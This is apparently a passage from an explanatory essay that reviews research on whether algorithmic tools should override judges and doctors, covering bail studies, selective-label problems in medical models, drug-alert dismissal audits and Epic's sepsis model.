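The first condition fails when a judge has useful information that is not in the file. Given two defendants with identical files, such a judge jails the one who is more likely to flee. Using released defendants to estimate how jailed defendants with the same files would have behaved then makes the jailed defendants seem safer than they are and the judge seem worse, and this error grows with the judge's skill.

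Without the first condition, Liu, Molinari and Velez can only give a range of possible answers, but a range is sometimes enough. For one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness, they fill in every missing outcome so that the existing algorithm is right. If another algorithm is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it must be better whatever the missing outcomes are. In the first bail example, the same test would mean assuming that all 100 unknown defendants would have fled. The algorithm loses that test by 160 to 105, so the first judge's records alone do not settle whether the algorithm is better than the judge.

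The second condition often fails too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model trained on released defendants then has few or no murder cases to learn from, so its prediction for someone accused of murder is a guess based on people accused of other things. Common statistical corrections give extra weight to the kinds of people who are rare in the data, so they can't correct for kinds that are missing entirely.

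De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts almost always make the same choice, a model should treat that choice as correct. They tried this with calls to a child-abuse hotline, where officials learn what happened to a child only if a call worker opens an investigation. In a version of the data with partly artificial outcomes, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed. Testing the model only on investigated calls did not reveal this problem. The proposed solution depends on experts being right when they agree, and the researchers acknowledge that agreement can come from a shared bias.

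### A randomised experiment with judges

All these methods rely on records of decisions that judges made for their own reasons. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. When someone first appears in court there after an arrest, a judge either releases them on a promise to return or requires cash bail. A risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and about eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers showed the judge this recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

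Random assignment lets researchers measure the effect of the advice despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge releases 500 people who go on to commit no new crime, and with advice, 520. Both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, so whatever that number is, releasing 20 more of them means about 20 fewer face needless bail.

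The results reported so far cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but still went against it in a substantial share of cases. The advice did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate, the rate of needless bail, or the rate at which released people committed new crimes.

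The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions. They could give only a range, because the judge had imposed bail on some people whom the tool would have released. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge. The researchers found no clear difference in how often each would have released someone who then committed a crime. Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

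Whether this makes the judge better depends on how someone weighs the two errors. The data show the judge doing better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime, which means requiring cash bail only when the chance of a new crime is at least 64%. Below that threshold, the results for defendants as a whole don't show who would do better. Among non-white defendants, the judge made significantly fewer errors even when both kinds counted equally. The tool did not clearly do better at any weighting the researchers tried.

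The results are also limited to one county, and the researchers describe them as an illustration of their method until the full data are in. They define a correct decision by what the person would do if released without bail, which leaves out whether bail would have prevented the crime.

The Wisconsin and New York results are compatible. The PSA, used in Wisconsin, is a simple scoring system, and its formula recommended bail more often than the judge imposed it. Some of the needless bail it recommended may result from the formula's cut-off, which a court could change. In the New York study, Kleinberg and colleagues built a more complex algorithm and set it to release as many people as the judges did. They measured missed court dates, while the main Wisconsin results concern new crimes.

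Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which a judge should simply follow the tool. Their standard was demanding, because the tool had to do better than the judge even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. It met that standard only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, as well as a warning for violence. Following the tool in those cases would have lowered the error rate by an estimated 0.4 percentage points.

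Studies without random assignment have found much less consistent effects from the PSA. In the supplement to their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues describe places that adopted it as part of wider reforms. In two of them, more people were released without bail and missed court dates did not change. In another, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%, and in a fourth they eventually rose. Because other reforms happened at the same time, nobody can say how much the PSA contributed. In an earlier randomised trial, a different, simpler tool combined with phone reminders raised the share of defendants released without bail from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates.

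### Heart patients whom nobody tested

Doctors create selective labels when they decide whom to test. To confirm a blocked heart artery, they usually have to thread a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels, and they do this only for patients they are worried about. A model trained on those patients can learn a relationship that is the opposite of the one that holds for everyone else.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but 100 of them have a blockage that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors use symptoms and blood tests to decide whom to check for a blockage, so they check 90 of the 100 ill patients but only 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 300 of them have a blockage. In this group, doctors check 90% of the ill patients and 90% of the healthy ones.

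| | Ill, among tested patients | Ill, among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 50% (90 of 180) | 1.2% (10 of 820) |
| Abnormal ECG | 30% (270 of 900) | 30% (30 of 100) |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will learn to associate normal ECGs with higher risk than abnormal ones. It would predict well for other tested patients but badly for untested ones, the patients a hospital would want it to check.

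In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this pattern in emergency department data. They trained three ECG models to predict who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed, using data from patients who had the invasive test. The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing.

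Part of that drop could come from a change in what the researchers measured. Nobody knows which untested patients had a blockage, so the researchers counted deaths and other serious heart problems within 30 days. But models trained to detect types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG kept an AUC of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored only 0.310. The change in outcome can't easily explain that contrast, so how doctors chose patients for testing is probably much of the cause.

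A hospital that knew only the first set of AUCs might let such a model overrule a doctor who had decided against testing, even though the model's predictions for untested patients were worse than chance.

### When treatment changes the outcome

In many medical records the outcome is known for every patient, but only under the treatment the patient received. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predicting outcomes like these from predicting outcomes that the decision doesn't affect. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a doctor who thinks a patient is likely to die will try to prevent it, and if the doctor succeeds, the record shows a survivor.

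*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the standard example. In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that those at low risk could be treated at home. One system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the records, but it would have been a terrible reason to send them home, because hospitals had usually admitted such patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them.

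Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, and 50 die. With ordinary care, 200 would have died. Among 1,000 pneumonia patients without asthma who receive ordinary care, 100 die. A model trained on these records would correctly predict that asthma patients die half as often as the others. If the hospital then let the model decide who needed intensive care, asthma patients would be the first to lose it, and 150 more of them would die.

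The same figures would make the doctors look careless. They sent 1,000 apparently low-risk patients to intensive care, and 950 survived. Someone grading their decisions by the outcomes could count 950 false alarms, although the treatment saved 150 of those patients. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more accurate model of the same records would correct this error.

In the 1990s project, a neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided against using it on patients. They could correct the asthma rule once they knew about it, but they worried that the network might have learned similar rules they couldn't see. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was about as accurate and that doctors could read and edit. Such rules are easier to find in that model, though someone who knows how the hospital treats its patients still has to recognise them.

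### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a hospital can harm patients by following a model's predictions, even while the model continues to rank patients well.

Suppose a hospital gives the same treatment to 200 cancer patients. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive for a year, and so do 70 of the 100 with slow-growing ones. A model trained on these results predicts survival rates of 40% and 70%. The hospital decides that treatment is not worthwhile for anyone with less than a 50% chance of surviving, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. Without treatment, only 20% of them survive for a year.

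| | Before the hospital uses the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Under the policy, twenty more patients die in every 200, but the model's AUC goes up because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened, which makes it easier to predict who will survive. Four in five patients with fast-growing tumours now die, so a doctor who had wanted to keep treating them would seem to have been too hopeful.

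A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40% of these patients would survive and only 20% did. But calibration also gets worse when a model helps patients. If a warning prompts doctors to give a treatment that works, fewer patients die than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed the outcomes it predicts, and so has been no use for decisions. Retraining the model on the new records would restore its calibration and hide the harm, because the model would then correctly predict 20% survival for patients who get no treatment.

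Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should treat adopting a prediction tool as a change of policy and measure its effect on people's lives. In the cancer example, the hospital could have randomly assigned patients to the old policy of treating everyone or to the new rule. Patients with slow-growing tumours would get the treatment either way, so the hospital would only need to randomise the others. After a year, it would find that twice as many of those other patients had survived under the old policy.

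## When does disagreeing with a model show that a person is mistaken?

Even a complete record of outcomes would not show why a person disagreed with a model. Suppose a model puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 40%, well above the level at which the judge usually jails people, and the judge releases him. There are three possible explanations:

- The judge made a mistake and underestimated the risk.
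- The judge has a different aim. The judge accepts the 40% but thinks jail would do unusual harm, because the defendant is the only carer for two children.
- The judge has private information, such as a letter from an employer who has promised to drive the defendant to court, so the real risk is lower than 40%.

If a judge who disagrees with a model is mistaken, AI override would correct the mistake. If the judge has private information, override would discard it. If the judge has a different aim, override would replace it with the one the model's designers chose. That replacement might be right, for instance if the law forbids judges to consider a defendant's children, but a low error rate doesn't show who should choose the aim. Liu and colleagues point out that front-line staff who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it, so staff can often depart from its recommendations without being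 bad at prediction.

### Why choices alone can't reveal a mistake

Watching what people do, even over many cases, can't show what they want without further assumptions, so it isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a *reward function*, which records what the person wants and how much, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can fit any set of actions if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner.

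A man who refuses a biopsy when his risk of cancer is 12% might hate medical procedures and have reasoned well, or he might want a long life above everything else and have reasoned badly. Watching him make more decisions won't show which is true, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the man's behaviour isn't enough to identify what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, he might want to do exactly what he does and always succeed, or want the opposite of everything he does and always fail. A realistic account is longer because it has to describe which biases he has and how strongly each affects him. Even a plausible account of his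 wants is about as simple as its exact reverse, because reversing both the wants and the planner that turns them into actions leaves his behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible behaviour. These assumptions may be good. A doctor can ask a patient what he wants, but believing the answer also requires an assumption, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Anyone who calls a person irrational based on past choices has therefore assumed something about that person's aims, and should state the assumption so that others can dispute it.

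### The misranking test

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out which assumptions are enough to detect mistakes in decisions such as bail, hiring and medical diagnosis. A judge who makes no such mistakes predicts risk accurately from the file, may also have useful information that isn't in it, and jails anyone whose risk is above some threshold. Rambachan proves that any pattern of decisions fits this description if the threshold can vary with everything in the file, or if nothing is assumed about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In either case, no data could show that the judge was making mistakes.

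Researchers can detect a judge's mistakes if they make two assumptions. The first is that some facts in the file affect only the judge's prediction and not how the judge weighs the two kinds of error. For example, a judge might be more lenient towards young people whatever their risk, but care about past missed court dates only because they predict future ones. The second is a limit on how jailed defendants could have behaved if released, which researchers can estimate from the cases of more lenient judges who see similar defendants.

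Suppose a judge sees 2,000 defendants of the same age and race. Half have missed court before and half have not.

| | Released | Released and missed court | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court before | 400 | 140 (35%) | 600 |
| Never missed court | 800 | 60 (7.5%) | 200 |

The judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants who have never missed court before, and 60 of the 800 miss court. More lenient judges release 950 of every 1,000 similar defendants, and 50 of the 950 miss court. Even if the 50 they jail would all have missed court too, the total would be 100 per 1,000. Since 60 of the defendants the judge released missed court, at most 40 of the 200 in jail (20%) would have done so.

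The judge therefore released a group of defendants of whom 35% missed court and jailed a group of whom at most 20% would have. A single risk threshold can't explain both decisions. It would have to be at least 35%, because everyone released would be at or below it, and at most 20%, because everyone jailed would be at or above it. Private information can't explain the result either. If the judge had used it to release safer people, fewer than 35% of them would have missed court. Jailing 100 randomly chosen released defendants with past absences and releasing 100 jailed defendants without any would prevent about 15 or more missed court dates, without changing the number of people in jail.

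A judge who passes this test may still make mistakes. Passing means only that some threshold and some private information could explain the decisions.

### Prediction mistakes by New York judges

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. These judges heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and looked for misrankings among people of the same race and age group. After they corrected for the number of judges tested, five judges (20%) failed. When they instead let leniency depend on race and whether the charge was a felony, eight (32%) failed. The published paper also gives "at least 20%".

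The judges who failed did not distinguish enough between very safe and very risky defendants. Their largest misrankings all involved people in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. When the researchers looked only at the middle of the range, every judge passed.

Some of these apparent mistakes could still come from a different aim. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances missing from the data. A single parent may be more likely to miss court, and a judge may be more reluctant to jail one. The judge would then release some higher-risk people on purpose, which the test could count as a mistake. New York also changed its bail laws in 2019, so judges there may decide differently now.

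These results support override for certain decisions. The published paper concludes that replacing judges with an algorithm where they make systematic mistakes "dominates the status quo". In a 2022 draft, Rambachan estimated that replacing them only for the safest and riskiest defendants could improve welfare by up to 20%, where welfare combines the harm from missed court dates with the harm from jailing people. The effect of letting the algorithm decide every case depended on how heavily each harm counted, and under some weightings it reduced welfare by up to 25%. Rambachan and Ludwig found the same pattern in 2024. Even for the judges who had failed the test, full replacement brought no improvement or did worse over a wide middle range of weightings.

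These welfare figures are worst-case estimates, because nobody knows exactly how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A 25% loss means that the lowest level of welfare consistent with the data is 25% lower under the algorithm. The actual result of full replacement might be better.

### Judges who went against an algorithm's advice

The strongest evidence for the algorithm comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. In each case, the judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores and the algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. Judges went against the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

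Some of those departures might just mean that a judge wanted to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did. To remove that difference, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they work out what the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime) would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks people exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however strict or lenient the judge is. A higher rate means that the judge made worse choices than the algorithm about whom to release, and a lower rate means better choices.

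The results were bad for most judges:

- Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%.
- An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.
- An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.
- The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% figures in the *Review of Economic Studies* version. In the working paper, they calculate that the algorithm could have prevented about 300 offences a year while releasing as many people as the judges did. That algorithm was a fairly simple points system, and 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated one they built from the same information.

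They also estimate that releasing every defendant would have given a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people judges released. This strongly suggests that the judges chose badly, but releasing everyone would still have increased the total amount of misconduct. Judges released 83% of defendants, so their 15.9% comes to about 13 people per 100 who appeared before them, compared with nearly 15 if everyone had been released.

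### What the same-release-rate comparison assumes

The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. In this city, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that shift. For everyone below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing.

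Without this step, if the researchers had filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possibilities, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't need to extend far beyond the data. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and then allowed for the best and worst possibilities, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

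The comparison also assumes that judges have a single aim. The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and officials tell them so. A judge who knowingly releases a riskier defendant for the sake of the defendant's children breaks this rule, and the decision counts against the judge in the comparison. Other aims probably explain little of the gap between judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they gave more weight to more harmful crimes. In every group of defendants they examined, by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

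Private information seems to have helped some judges and misled others. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its data in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The worse judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which an unrelated person had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

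The differences between judges were not just luck, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too. But most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably who was better than the algorithm, so a court that wanted to exempt its best judges from override would have trouble identifying them. The share of judges who were better is also uncertain. The estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%.

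Judges in this city also had few chances to learn anything useful. They generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. The study is excellent evidence about decisions made this way, but weaker evidence about the decisions of a doctor who has spent half an hour with a patient.

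Similarly, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), whose work Angelova and colleagues cite, found that hiring managers who often went against a job test's recommendations made worse hires overall. But frequent departures are not always a bad sign. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

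### Why the Wisconsin experiment had a different result

The algorithm easily beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the tool in the randomised Wisconsin bail experiment did worse than the judge. Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies treat strictness. Angelova and colleagues compare rankings at the judge's own release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations at the tool's own cut-off. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge required cash bail from 25% of defendants, while the tool recommended it for 36%.

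The same tool can lose one comparison and win the other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released.

| | Released | Released and commit a crime | Jailed needlessly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 800 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 600 | 90 | 290 | 380 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 800 | 135 | 135 | 270 |

At its own cut-off, the tool makes 80 more errors than the judge because it jails so many people who would have stayed out of trouble. When the cut-off is set to match the judge's release rate, the tool makes 30 fewer errors than the judge. A court that plans to follow the tool's recommendations as they stand needs the first comparison, but one that can change the cut-off should look at both.

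The studies also measure different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues examine the decision to require cash bail, which some defendants then pay, whereas Angelova and colleagues examine whether the defendant was released. The Wisconsin conclusions need fewer assumptions because the researchers did not extrapolate beyond their data. But those results cover one county, and even in the mid-Atlantic city a few judges seem to have been better than the algorithm.

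Judges made the final decision in both places, so neither study shows what happens when a court takes that decision away from them. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds that advice from such tools has so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### Doctors who knew something the score left out

A person can be less accurate than a model overall and still know things that would improve it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge and applies it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home, and the researchers compared those decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure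 and pulse. They counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home but had to return within 30 days, which was the case for about 42% of patients.

| | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
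| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The argument from error implies that the score should overrule the doctors, because its most accurate cut-off is right 79% of the time and the doctors are right only 55% of the time. Few doctors would accept that cut-off, since using it would send home 27% of the serious cases. But even the cautious cut-off of 2 is more accurate than the doctors, and it misses only slightly more of the serious cases than they do.

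To find out whether the doctors knew anything useful that the score left out, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. They imagined swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had used only those nine facts, or added only guesswork, a swap would be as likely to improve the decisions as to worsen them.

Swapping the doctors' decisions for two patients changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one and sent the other home, and only one of the two was a serious case. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient with the serious case, which would be extremely unlikely by chance. The result holds no matter how one weighs missed cases against needless admissions.

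The doctors may have known whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and some patients' hospital records may not either. No algorithm that uses only the nine facts could make up for the missing information. An AI that used the full record and the doctor's notes might have much more information, so a hospital would need to repeat the test for any new system.

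The test could make doctors look more perceptive than they are, because it assumes that their decisions don't affect the outcome. But only admitted patients can receive urgent treatment in the hospital, and if some of them received treatment they didn't need, the records would wrongly count their admissions as correct. The problem is probably small, because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment in these hospitals and the researchers counted patients who had to come back.

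People can also notice when the software has gone wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova describe a case in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A child-abuse hotline gave its call workers a risk score for each call, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. This shows that they relied on more than the score, though not that they could have outperformed correct scores. A strict rule of following the score would have meant acting on the faulty ones.

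### Overriding only some of the disagreements

In the opening example of 1,000 questions, the person and the system disagreed 120 times, and the system was right in 80 of those cases. Suppose that in 30 of the disagreements, the person had information missing from the system's data, such as how a patient looked or what a relative said, and was right in 24 of them.

| | Person right | System right | Total |
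|---|---|---|---|
| Person examined something unrecorded | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Other disagreements | 16 | 74 | 90 |
| Total | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Overriding the person in all 120 disagreements gives 80 right answers. Letting the person decide the 30 and overriding only in the other 90 gives 24 + 74 = 98. Counting the 20 questions that both get wrong, total errors fall from 60 to 42. On their own, the person still makes 100 errors and the system 60, so nobody could have found this better policy from the overall error rates alone.

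The exception helps only if the person is right in more than half of the cases it covers. If the person were right in 15 of 30 cases, it would make no difference, and if they were right in only 10, it would lead to ten fewer correct answers. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would probably not have met this condition, because the extra facts they relied on made their decisions worse.

It also matters who decides that a case is an exception. Suppose the person can keep any decision by claiming to know something extra, and does so in 75 of the 120 disagreements. The claim is true in 30 of these, and the person is right in 24 of them. The claim is false in the other 45, and the person is right in only 8, the same rate as in the 45 disagreements where they make no claim. The system decides those last 45 and is right in 37. That makes 69 right answers in total, fewer than the 80 there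 would have been if the system had decided every case.

A hospital could limit such claims by asking doctors to record what they examined before they see the system's answer, then checking how often they were right in those cases. It could also show them which facts the system used, so that they don't count the same fact twice. Guo and Spiess (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* that people given only a recommendation may not be able to make good use of their private information and preferences. They propose software that highlights the few most relevant facts in each case and leaves the decision to the person. In a simulation based on survey data for about 1,500 homes, highlighting up to ten facts chosen for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always highlighting the same facts.

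## What happened when hospital software could interrupt or block doctors?

Hospital software could interrupt doctors, and sometimes block them, long before large language models existed. Most of this software checks prescriptions, and doctors dismiss most of its warnings. Audits of patients' records show that the high dismissal rate is not simply a result of doctors ignoring good advice. Two trials of more forceful alerts surprised the ethics boards that had approved them.

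### How an alert works

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes drug alerts at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. When a doctor enters a drug's name, dose and route (by mouth, for instance), software checks the entry against a commercial database of rules about, for example, the usual dose or safety in pregnancy. If the order breaks a rule, a line of text appears beside it. The doctor can dismiss the alert just by completing the order unchanged.

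Other hospitals use pop-ups, which make the doctor click a button or give a reason before continuing. A *hard stop* blocks the order entirely.

Over 18 months, doctors in the Seoul emergency department got alerts on about 14% of their orders and dismissed 64% of those alerts. Trainees dismissed 64% of theirs, and senior faculty 56%. Doctors dismissed a smaller share of alerts for the most seriously ill patients (57%) than for the least ill (69%), so they were paying at least some attention to the alerts.

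### Were the doctors right to dismiss them?

Nanji and colleagues audited dismissed alerts in two settings. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians dismissed 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and reviewers judged about 60% of the dismissals appropriate. In outpatient care, clinicians dismissed 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of 600 dismissals appropriate.

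Software that blocked every order in that outpatient sample would have stopped slightly more good decisions than bad ones. But that is an average, and the results differed greatly between types of alert.

| Type of alert | Appropriate dismissals, inpatients | Appropriate dismissals, outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 96.5% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 12% |

Kidney alerts warn that a drug or dose may be wrong for someone whose kidneys work poorly. Outpatient clinicians dismissed 78% of them, and reviewers judged most of those dismissals wrong. This is a good reason to strengthen kidney alerts, but not allergy alerts, which clinicians were nearly always right to dismiss.

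The outpatient reviewers read patients' charts and the medical literature, and revised their criteria for each type of alert until they agreed. They could not give clinicians credit for anything the clinicians knew but had not written in the charts.

A dismissal can also be "inappropriate" without injuring the patient. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care, focusing on the 62 clinicians who dismissed the most. Even in this group, 68.2% of 496 dismissals were appropriate. Of the 158 that were not, 28.5% put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 21.5% at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. These figures describe risks and don't show how many patients were harmed.

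Doctors can dismiss an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, dismissed 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, they followed the advice in more than half of the alerts they dismissed.

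### A perfect doctor would also dismiss most alerts

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) later audited the Seoul emergency department more closely in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts with access to each patient's record, including laboratory results. They judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately.

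| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert irrelevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant, so a perfect doctor would have dismissed the other 354 (92.7%). The real doctors dismissed 92.9%. Their dismissal rate was almost the same as a perfect doctor's, yet they wrongly dismissed 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

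So the dismissal rate is poor evidence of whether the doctors were careless or careful. Nearly all of their dismissals were right. If the software had blocked all 355 orders whose alerts they dismissed, it would have prevented 15 mistakes but also stopped 340 sound orders.

The software may have partly caused the 15 mistakes. Park and colleagues suggest *alert fatigue* as an explanation, which is the tendency to overlook important alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. If they are right, a hospital that responds to missed alerts by adding more could cause more of the errors it wants to prevent. The reviewers classified the eight inappropriate responses to irrelevant alerts as unintended harmful effects of the alerts.

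These percentages cover only 20 kinds of alert, which the researchers deliberately chose from those doctors often dismissed, and exclude drug interaction alerts. A less selective sample would probably contain more relevant alerts. The researchers also counted an alert as dismissed if a doctor cancelled the order but placed it again within 48 hours, which the earlier study of the same department had not done. The reviewers agreed only moderately about whether alerts were relevant (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less about whether the doctors had responded well (0.28).

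### The Epic sepsis model

Like prescription alerts, which usually follow fixed rules, software that predicts illness can produce many false alarms. The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic records system many American hospitals use. An outside test found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

That test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases. Patient Safety Solutions reports that only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time.

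The same test counted clinicians as having missed sepsis if they did not give antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 7% of the patients they missed. Giving the model the last word would therefore have caught very few of these cases. This makes the 7% figure more useful than the test's better-known result for deciding who should prevail when the model and clinicians disagree.

Some of the gap between Epic's own figures and the test came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on imprecise billing codes. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first version from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

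In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It beat the first version on every measure at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Its warnings typically came 2 to 10 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

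The sepsis score still raised many false alarms. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case in the next 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 out of 100 at one site to 37 at another, so a cut-off that works well in one hospital could be badly wrong in another.

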